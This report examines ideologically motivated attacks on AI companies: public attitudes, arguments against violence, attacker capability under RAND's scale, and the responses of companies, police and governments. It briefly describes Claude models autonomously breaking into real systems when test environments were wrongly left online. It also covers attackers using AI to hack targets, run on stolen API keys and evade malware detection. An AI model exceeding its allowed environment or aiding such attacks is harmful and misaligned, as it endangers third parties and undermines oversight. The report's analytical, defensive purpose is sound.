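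Polls on violence cover politics in general, not attacks on AI companies, and their results vary widely with how the question is asked. According to Claremont McKenna College's *Fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll*, 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one of the circumstances listed. The most common, chosen by 28%, was a government violating individual rights. Respondents could have been picturing anything from a riot to a war of independence.

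Gallup warns that general questions may overstate support for violence, because many people don't have extreme acts in mind and far fewer accept assault or murder when asked about them specifically. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI system interviewed people about their answers. Most of those who had said yes had misunderstood the question, and some took "force" to mean legal pressure or the use of the army. *Support for Violence in the U.S.* gives preliminary results from a similar test in September 2025, in which 502 people answered two questions from a YouGov poll.

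The trend in measured support for political violence may be more reliable than the level, since people probably misread a badly worded question in much the same way each year. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, a summary of surveys that began in 2022, lists a preprint that found less support for political violence in mid-2026. Opposition to data centres was rising quickly at about that time, so hostility to AI can evidently grow without public support for violence growing too.

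### Whether a high risk would justify violence

*You can't trust violence* complains that people who reject the fear of extinction from AI often say anyone who sincerely held it would be bombing AI companies. They usually mean that the fear is insincere, but the argument deserves an answer because somebody might accept it.

Someone who only counts lives could see killing one executive as justified if enough lives are at stake. Suppose AI threatens all eight billion people alive, and an attack would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. On those assumptions, the attack would save 8,000 lives on average.

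By the same arithmetic, if the attack raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would kill 8,000 people on average. The attacker therefore can't use the huge stakes to justify the attack without knowing whether it would help or harm, and there are good reasons to expect harm. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder.

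An attack would also do little to stop AI even without a backlash. As with Kaczynski's victims, someone else would take the victim's job, and rival developers would carry on. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns sought independence or a change of regime, and groups may choose violence when their prospects are already poor, so the figures are only loosely relevant to AI.

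These replies all depend on consequences, and someone could convince himself that his own plan was an exception. The reply that killing is wrong whatever the forecast leaves no room for that. Ordinary morality allows force in defence of others when a threat is immediate and nothing else would stop it. An AI executive at home does not pose that kind of threat, and people who fear AI can still vote, sue, protest and lobby. A rule that let people kill because of their own forecasts would also let people with different forecasts kill. Someone who believed that slowing AI would cause millions of deaths could use it to justify killing campaigners or regulators, and some abortion clinic bombers reasoned similarly. PauseAI's position that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for" is therefore stronger than a purely tactical objection.

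### The dispute over Yudkowsky's article

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, is the writer most often accused of encouraging violence. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should agree on limits, track sales of the necessary chips, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," and accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt.

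According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the philosopher Émile Torres warned in 2025 that people in this community might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. *You can't trust violence* defends Yudkowsky's article by arguing that it called for state enforcement, and that state force could hardly have a more legitimate use than preventing everyone's death.

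The defenders are right about what the article proposed. A treaty would apply to every developer, and a government would know in advance what would lead to a strike and could avoid one by complying. Neither is true of a firebombing. Yudkowsky has also opposed attacks by individuals. But his critics have a reasonable objection to the proposal itself, since an airstrike could kill the people inside a data centre and a nuclear war would kill far more people than any lone attacker could.

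His critics could also reasonably worry about a reader who accepts that the stakes justify bombing but expects governments to do nothing. Abrams makes the related point that people who think a catastrophe is close may lose patience with slow democratic processes. Nobody has shown that the article had this effect on anyone, and the published accounts of the Altman suspect's document do not establish whether he had read the article.

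### The radical flank effect

The claim that violence would discredit the movement is partly testable. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's extreme wing on public support for its moderate wing. A radical group could increase that support by making the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or reduce it by discrediting both groups.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group, whose tactics and aims varied. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence, because the moderate group then seemed less extreme. Radical aims alone did not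 have this effect.

The radical group itself tends to lose support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters did something highly disruptive or harmful. Participants saw these protesters as less moral and identified with them less.

Evidence from real events suggests that disruption and violence affect public support differently. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The increase was small, and there was no comparison group that had never heard of the protest. Muñoz and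 Anduiza (2019) studied a riot that broke out in Barcelona during a survey there. Support for 15-M, a largely peaceful protest movement, was 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it.

If these results carry over to AI, Stop AI's sit-ins could slightly help PauseAI, even while annoying the public. The results give much less reason to expect a firebombing to help. The 2022 experiments tested reactions to short descriptions of groups, not to the attempted murder of a well-known person. Contrast with a radical group can also only help a moderate group if people see the two as separate. After the attack on Altman's home, some online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", although he had never attended any of PauseAI's events.

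## How capable these attackers are

Most people who have attacked AI companies out of belief used cheap methods that take little skill. None is known to have broken in and stolen the weights of a leading model. An insider could do far more damage than these attackers have. AI tools also now let one outsider do work that used to take a team.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) rates attackers' operational capacity on a five-step scale, from OC1 to OC5, based on their people, time, money and existing equipment. Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The study also lists 38 attack methods in nine groups and scores each method's feasibility at each level. A score of 1 means a single attempt has at most a 20% chance of success, 3 means 40 to 60%, and 5 means more than 80%. The last column of the table counts the methods that score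 at least 3.

| Level | Comparable to | Time and maximum budget | Examples | Methods scoring 3 or more, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 3 |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security, with their own equipment | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 5 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major existing infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months, $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 19 |
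| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's support | A year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 29 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | 36 |

The scores come from 32 experts, mostly security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. Some gave ranges or comments instead of exact scores, so RAND looked for the centre of their opinions rather than calculating a strict average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3, where nearly all known ideological attackers belong, than about states. They agreed less about bribery, break-ins and other methods outside ordinary computer security. None of the six expert groups RAND lists specialised in extremism or protest movements.

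An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a complete theft usually takes several successes in a row. By RAND's scores, an amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of tricking an employee into giving access, and a 20 to 40% chance of expanding illegitimate access. If these chances are independent, the amateur manages both steps only 8 to 24% of the time, and would still have to copy the weights. An OC3 team has a better than 80% chance at each step, and so a better than 64% chance at both. The experts also assumed an average technology company with ordinary protections, and a leading AI developer should be harder to steal from.

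### Why the scores overstate a typical activist

OC3 includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, whom RAND grouped together because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. Each score describes whichever member of the group is best at that method, so hardly any real attacker would be that good at everything. OC3 gets a 4 for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, which is plausible for ten professional hackers but not for most disgruntled employees. It gets a 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems, where an employee probably has the advantage.

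A campaigner who is good with computers belongs at OC1, or perhaps OC2. At OC1, only three methods score 3: exploiting unpatched software, tricking people, and using exposed passwords or keys. At OC2, two more methods score 3: making an AI model run harmful code, and spreading through a system after getting in.

The scores may be too low for attackers who don't mind going to prison. An armed break-in, for example, scores 1 at every level up to OC3, but these attackers could still attempt one. Attempting a break-in is much easier than leaving with a copy of the weights, however.

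### What the scale leaves out

RAND's scores cover only the theft of weights, so applying the scale to outages, poisoned data or violence can mislead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses RAND's levels to model several kinds of cybercrime, and assigns denial-of-service attacks to a criminal syndicate at OC3. Yet Anonymous Sudan rented out its attack tool for $100 a day, so someone with an amateur's budget of $1,000 could have used it for ten days without the skill needed to build it.

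Violence can cost even less. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament at $75. It also estimates that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on the nerve gas it released in Tokyo in 1995, nearly seven times the budget of an OC4 operation. Ideological attackers are therefore not always poor or amateurish, but no violent anti-AI group is known to have resources like Aum's.

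The table compares the main targets by what believers have achieved so far.

| Target | Most that believers are known to have achieved | Skill needed | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | ChatGPT down for about 90 minutes, according to prosecutors | Low, if someone rents out a tool | Filters and spare capacity |
| Model weights | No confirmed case, as the motives for known leaks are unclear | High for outsiders, low for some insiders | Limits on who can copy the weights |
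| Private code | No confirmed case | High, but falling with AI | Prompt updates and separate logins |
| Training images | No known damage to a commercial model | Low, with free software | Programs that remove the changes |
| Training text | Small amounts in public collections | Low | Dilution by other text, and later training |
| AI search answers | A false claim shown to users | Very low | The company can correct it quickly |
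| Executives and staff | A small fire at Sam Altman's gate, allegedly | Very low | Guards, and most opponents' refusal to use violence |
| Offices | Broken windows in Montreal | Very low | Work continues elsewhere |
| Data centres | Acid balloons, with no known effect | Low to reach one, high to stop its work | Backup power and other sites |
| Public power supply | Up to four days without power for Berlin households | Moderate | Data centres can often keep running |

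The attacks that need the least skill do the least to slow AI. A person can break a window or throw a firebomb with no training, and may kill someone, but the company's computers keep working. Stealing model weights or halting a large training run would matter more to the company, but outsiders need much more skill to do either. Ideologically motivated attackers therefore already have enough skill to get publicity, but probably not enough to stop AI development.

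### Many attempts

A low chance of success at each attempt can still add up. RAND points out that its scores describe one operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises if many people try. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 50 people each have a 2% chance of breaking into a company, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets in is about 64%. With 10 people it would be 18%, and with 100 it would be 87%. RAND's lowest score, 1, covers chances of up to 20%, so a method with that score isn't necessarily safe to ignore.

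Attempts on one company are not independent, though, because they all meet the same defences. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has a serious weakness, which each attacker would then have a 20% chance of exploiting. If it has no such weakness, every attacker fails, however many there are. Each attacker's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is now only about 10%, because someone will almost certainly exploit the weakness if it exists.

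Attackers and defenders also learn from earlier attempts. A company that notices an attack may fix the weakness before the next person tries. But if an attacker publishes a method that works, others may copy it before the company reacts.

A method that works against one company can also work against others that use the same software, because they share its flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found a method that worked against one AI vendor, then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

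The criminal also tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. This is only weak evidence that the model was secure. If each of twelve routes had an independent 5% chance of working, there would still be a 54% chance that all of them failed.

This is hard to apply to ideologically motivated attackers because nobody knows how many have tried. Companies face hostile traffic constantly but rarely learn the motive behind it. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI believed an earlier breach of its systems was carried out by one individual without ties to a foreign power, but did not report a motive. Physical attacks are much rarer than online ones, so repeated attempts add less to that risk.

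### What an insider can do

An insider starts with access that an outsider might spend months trying to get, and may also know where the company keeps valuable files and which actions would look unusual. RAND therefore places insiders at OC3 even if they have little money or hacking skill. The leaks of LLaMA and miqu apparently began with people the developers had given access to.

Defences designed for outsiders can miss the risk from insiders. RAND defines five security levels to match its five levels of attackers. The second, SL2, doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer whose framework aimed roughly at SL2 for several kinds of misuse. A company could fully meet that target and still have little protection from its own staff.

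Ideas are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It draws on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways to obtain such techniques. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation. They considered leaks from former employees feasible even at OC1, since these people can still remember how the company's models work.

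Background checks at hiring can't detect that an employee will come to oppose AI years later, when they may have more access. Unlike a spy, such an employee has little reason to leak anything and would have to damage or delay the work instead. Backups and colleagues' checks limit how much one employee can destroy, and the company can usually narrow down who had access. The employee can also resign, speak publicly or go to a regulator, which may have more effect than sabotage and carries less legal risk.

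Insider sabotage of AI training has happened, but the known case wasn't ideological. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with its model training. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy about how the company allocated resources. There appears to be no publicly known case of an employee sabotaging a model out of opposition to AI.

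That is only modest reassurance, because companies have good reason to keep such cases quiet and a deliberate fault can look like an ordinary mistake. Still, leading AI companies employ thousands of people, some of whom have publicly voiced serious fears about the technology, and known dissent has nearly always taken the form of open letters, resignations and warnings.

### What AI adds

Hacking used to require long training or the money to hire someone who had it. AI models can now write attack programs, search systems for weaknesses and sort stolen data. Anthropic summed up the change in the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It based this on misuse of Claude that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

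In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and companies that supply them with software. This one person tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. The stolen material went into a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

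The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from other Claude customers, which hid its requests among those of the keys' owners. Its targets were political, but an opponent of AI who was willing to use the technology could use the same methods against an AI company.

The case is strong evidence of what one person did with AI, but weaker evidence of uplift, the extra ability AI gives an attacker, because nobody knows what this hacktivist could have done without it. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but had no comparison group. It also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. Its claim that AI turns low-level hacktivists into attackers of the kind usually linked to states is therefore an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company that sells AI and security tools.

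### The Hacktron test

A test that became public in September 2026 shows how quickly the tools are improving. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code. They began with OpenAI's public user forum, which still used a vulnerable version of a software component, though the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier.

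The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack that worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's, which had an extra protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way past the protection. The researchers then used a mistake in OpenAI's login system to take over an employee's account, which gave them access to the code. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". None of the reports mentions access to model weights.

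The whole process took less than 72 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The researchers proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code, then stopped. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) dates the start to July 23, while Deutscher places the work in June.

This is the closest thing to a comparison in the public record, because the same people attacked the same target with an older model and a newer one. It suggests the newer model mattered a great deal, but it was a single trial, and the researchers had already done a day's work when Opus 5 arrived. They were also professionals, so the trial can't show what an untrained activist would have achieved with either model.

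An earlier Hacktron experiment gives some idea of how much expertise was involved. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that the company's technical chief spent about a week and $2,283 building an attack on an outdated version of the browser engine behind Chrome. He gave Claude roughly 20 hours of guidance. The cost is well within an OC2 budget and far below the $500,000 that RAND quoted for a Chrome attack, though an outdated version is much easier to attack than a current one. An amateur could probably have raised the money but would probably have lacked the expertise to guide Claude.

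### What an unskilled person could do

Accidents at Anthropic suggest that human guidance is becoming less necessary. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises because the test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. In one case, the fictional company the model had to attack shared its name with a real one. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, without a person choosing each step.

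Those tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. An attacker would have to get around such safeguards or use an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones.

To measure uplift properly, researchers would give the same hacking tasks to two similar groups of beginners, only one of which could use AI, and compare their results. None of the evidence above comes from such a trial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* doesn't measure uplift either, because it models AI's effect on attackers instead of observing it.

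On present evidence, AI greatly increases what a moderately skilled person can do alone. It probably helps beginners too, but how much is unclear. RAND's scores date from 2024, and RAND marked tricking people, cracking passwords and attacks specific to AI as methods that could change very quickly. A lone activist who fitted OC1 when the study appeared may now be able to do some of what RAND then expected only from OC2 or OC3 attackers. AI has changed physical attacks much less, since the main obstacles there are guards, locks and an attacker's reluctance to hurt people.

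### The same tools for defenders

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The Hacktron researchers reported their finding to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within about 14 hours and paid them $6,500. A company can let an AI model study its complete source code, which outsiders usually can't see. Developers of the most capable models can also use them before anyone else.

But finding a flaw isn't enough, because a fix protects only those who install it. The fix for the flaw in OpenAI's forum had existed for about a year. AI can also help attackers evade defences. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious programs, then rewrite the programs until they went undetected. Activists could, at least in principle, use the same techniques.

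The balance is likely to differ between organisations. A large AI company can pay for constant testing and repair a fault overnight, while a think tank, a local council or a volunteer software project may have nobody on duty. The French-speaking hacktivist's victims were mostly less protected organisations like these. Ideologically motivated attackers with AI tools may therefore do more harm to the smaller groups around the AI industry, including its suppliers and the officials who approve its buildings, than to the companies that develop the models.

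## How companies, police and governments respond

Companies and police mostly respond to ideologically motivated attackers as they do to other attackers, with locks, guards and prosecutions. The most disputed response is watching people who oppose AI. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to do this, although the evidence behind the reports is for something narrower.

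### Deterring people who accept arrest

Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Neither does much to deter someone who signs his own manifesto. Imprisoning him prevents further attacks while he is inside, but not the first one. The threat of prosecution has more effect on people he may need, such as someone who rents out an attack tool, and on the many hacktivists who hide because they fear arrest.

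The best response therefore depends on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's aim | What works poorly | What has a better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a company | Making attacks costly, since floods are cheap to rent | Filters that prevent a visible outage; arresting people who sell attacks |
| Open AI to everyone | Pointing to the company's losses | Limits on copying weights; published models |
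| Stop AI | Long sentences, if the attacker expects prison | Guards; warnings from people who know the attacker |
| Make money under a cause's name | Answering the stated cause | Ordinary criminal investigation |
| Serve a state under a cause's name | Charges against people who stay abroad | Seizing websites, sanctions, diplomacy |

### Protection that works whatever the motive

Limits on who can copy a model's weights work against spies, thieves and idealists. RAND's 2024 study recommended keeping the weights on a few well-guarded systems, giving fewer people access and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. A company can also require two people to approve any copy. If one employee in 200 would leak a model, and the company picks the second approver at random, the chance that both approvers are willing is one in 40,000. The chance would be higher if a leaker could choose a friend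 as the second approver or deceive whoever was picked.

A cap on outgoing data gives security staff more time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, compared with about 14 hours at the speed of the LLaMA download. The cap also slows down researchers who need the weights.

Developers adopt most of these measures by choice. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, compared four ways for the United States to improve security, after examining seven compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care:

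- Congress could set standards for every high-risk developer and enforce them with inspections, test attacks and penalties, including suspension of operations.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help such as shared intelligence and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues expect legal standards to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to provide the least security and impose the lightest burden. Only their plan for legal standards includes protection for whistleblowers. They focused largely on theft by states, but an activist could also exploit a weakness that an inspector might find, such as too many people being able to copy a model.

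### Guards, offices and spending

Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his base salary, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). It spent another $1.29 million on his sister Daniela, the company's president. The measures included bodyguards, home surveillance and cars with drivers. The table compares his protection with that of other technology executives, using Lin, Fortune (2025) and Sherwood News. Cells are blank where these reports gave no figure.

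| Executive | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | $24 million | $27.2 million | $25.1 million |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | | $6.8 million | |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | $2.2 million | $3.5 million | |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | | | $2.75 million |
| Tim Cook, Apple | $2.4 million | $1.4 million | |

Spending on executive security was already rising across American business before the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Sherwood News reports that median spending among S&P 500 companies that provide it rose by about 136% between 2021 and 2025, to $130,468. These figures predate the attack, so they can't show how companies reacted to it. Demand seems to have grown further since then. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, Rory Moran of United Security reported "a clear uptick" in recent months, though his company sells executive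 security.

Several threats against Anthropic became public in 2026. Days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into the lobby of its San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". That month, a man who had applied for a job under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children, saying the company had stolen his work. In June, a customer who wanted a refund threatened to come to the office with a pistol. None of these accounts describes a clear belief about AI in general, and the last threat arose from an ordinary commercial dispute. A company needs protection from all of these people, but counting them as anti-AI extremists would exaggerate the size of the movement.

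The security firm Liferaft found that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The firebombing happened during that period and gave people a reason to post about it. The number of threats could still be small if it started low. Liferaft also has a commercial interest in reporting a rise, because it sells threat monitoring.

Guards protect a few executives much better than they protect thousands of employees, and they can also go on strike. The investigative reporter Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices authorised a strike over pay around the start of September 2026. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home.

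### What Anthropic monitors

The reports of a surveillance system, including the one by Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, followed Boguslaw's article by a day. He relied on job advertisements, a 2025 podcast with two Anthropic security managers and earlier newspaper stories. Together with Anthropic's own advertisements, they show five kinds of monitoring:

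- **Activism as a category:** In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats, and listed activism alongside terrorism, crime and spying by states. Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, an advertisement for a more senior post, has a similar list.
- **Protests:** Anthropic pays Samdesk, a company that detects emerging incidents, for alerts. One alert gave about an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward, and guards took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.
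- **Individuals:** A separate team assesses people and groups who might endanger staff. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Analyst* refers to "persons of concern", and another copy of the advertisement has the analyst watching social media and dark web forums. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour over time to catch escalation early.
- **Conversations with Claude:** Anthropic told police about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Amodei "in his sights".
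- **Employees:** Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes a job that includes technical analysis and sensitive interviews.

Anthropic has a security department with analysts and outside suppliers, and nothing published shows a single new system built to follow activists. One of the managers spoke of moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that Anthropic can predict who will commit a crime. There is also no evidence that Anthropic investigated anyone at the protest or used Claude to monitor the event. Its rules for customers forbid using Claude for predictive policing.

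The programme also began before the firebombing, since the podcast dates from 2025 and the managers described a protest from the year before.

The critics still have a good point about the advertisements, which list activism without the word "violent". The senior post requires "ethical judgment", but its advertisement includes no rule that would keep a peaceful organiser's name out of the files. Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions. Three days after his report was published, Ulaş (2026) wrote in a Turkish report, *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, that the company rejects the allegations.

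The case of the Claude user shows how hard such judgements are. The man later said he had been joking. Police did not arrest or charge him. Anthropic banned his account but refused to give police the messages, citing its policy. The refusal protected his privacy but left officers unable to properly assess the accusation. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, the law professor Eric Goldman expressed some sympathy for the company, which could be liable if it stayed silent and someone died. He added that as AI companies become "more hated", they will face more pressure to report innocent people.

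### Criminal charges and the terrorism label

Prosecutors have not needed special laws about AI. They used computer-crime law against Anonymous Sudan, and attempted murder, arson and explosives charges in the Altman case. Words alone can also be a crime, but American courts allow this only in limited circumstances. The Supreme Court protects speech that advocates violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. To convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as threatening violence.

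The United States has no separate federal crime of domestic terrorism. Federal law defines the term as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government, among other aims. The label mainly affects which investigators take a case and, for some offences, how long the sentence is. In September 2025 President Trump ordered federal counterterrorism teams to pursue organised political violence. His memorandum, NSPM-7, lists anti-capitalism among the beliefs behind such violence but doesn't mention AI. An anarchist who attacks a data centre would therefore fit the memorandum's description better than an attacker who fears that AI will cause human extinction, even if both did the same damage.

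British law defines terrorism more broadly. Serious damage to property or serious interference with an electronic system can qualify if the person acts for an ideological cause and aims to influence the government or intimidate the public. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation after its members damaged two military aircraft. Police then arrested more than 2,000 people, mostly for holding signs that supported the group. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026 but left it in force while the government appealed. A similar ban on an anti-AI group that damaged property could make thousands of peaceful sympathisers liable to arrest.

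Governments have also focused more on protecting infrastructure. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which entitles them to more government help in an emergency. In January 2026, weeks after the second Berlin blackout, the German parliament passed a law that requires operators of critical facilities to assess their risks and prepare for attacks. In the United States, according to Boguslaw, Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. He fears that officials would then treat ordinary opponents of data centres as extremists. After large pipeline protests in 2016, several American states passed laws that punish trespass at pipelines and similar sites more heavily.

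Official threat assessments have mostly placed hostility to technology in older categories. In 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published five categories of domestic terrorism threat. One covers animal-rights and environmental extremism, but none specifically covers opposition to technology, so an attack like the one on Altman's home would probably be classified under "all other" threats. In its 2021 terrorism report, Europol described scepticism about technology as a newer theme among left-wing and anarchist extremists, and Germany's domestic intelligence service treats the Vulkangruppe attacks as left-wing extremism. These categories fit the European anarchists but make it harder to track people whose main concern is AI.

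### Whether to watch what people say

Security staff argue that someone should watch for warning signs because attackers often reveal their plans beforehand. Mauro Lubrano told Dawn that the term "lone wolves" is misleading because such attackers belong to online networks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. This shows that tracking can find people who later cause trouble, but not how many others the company tracked who never did anything.

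Screening angry posts about AI for potential attackers is likely to flag many harmless people. Suppose a company screens 100,000 people who post such messages, ten of whom are planning an attack, and its method flags 90% of the planners and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would be planning an attack. Looking only for specific threats would produce far fewer false alarms, but it could easily have missed the suspect in the Altman case, who never explicitly called for violence on PauseAI's forum.

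Civil-liberties groups argue that surveillance discourages people from lawful dissent. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in June 2013, which suggests people avoid even legal reading when they think somebody is watching. AI also makes surveillance cheaper. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes an Anthropic report that found a single consultant for Mali's security authorities had used Claude to build a surveillance system that collects mobile data.

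So far, there is better evidence on how police respond to environmental activists than on how they respond to anti-AI activists. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, spent seven years undercover among environmental campaigners. In April 2009, police used his information to arrest 114 people before a planned occupation of a coal-fired power station. Courts later overturned 20 convictions because prosecutors had withheld his recordings. In 2021, a tribunal found that the police had violated the rights of a woman he deceived into a relationship, including her right to freedom of expression.

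In 2010, the US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of Greenpeace and other groups. He found that some had a weak basis, and that agents had classed non-violent civil disobedience as terrorism, which put some activists on a watch list. He did not find that the FBI had chosen the groups for their views. The FBI had more success against the Earth Liberation Front's main cell, where it began with actual arsons and used an informer.

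It is less certain that heavy policing pushes activists towards violence. The criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland and found that some were followed by more attacks and only one by a lasting fall. But climate activists in Britain, including members of Just Stop Oil, are not known to have turned to violence so far. In 2024 a judge jailed five of the group's supporters for four to five years for planning the 2022 motorway disruption, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. The group gave up disruptive protests in 2025, saying it had won its main demand.

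Monitoring could also deprive companies of their best source of warnings. Members of Stop AI reported their own co-founder, while no surveillance programme is known to have uncovered an attack on an AI company. Activists who believe a company keeps files on them may hesitate to warn it. A company could reduce this risk by publishing what it collects, limiting files on individuals to people who have made threats or shown signs of planning violence, and letting an outsider check its practices. It could still read public notices of protests to plan an executive's route.

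Rules about rhetoric are harder to justify. After the firebombing, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is reasonable advice, but a government that punished alarming forecasts would also silence researchers who have good reasons for them.

### Other routes for objections

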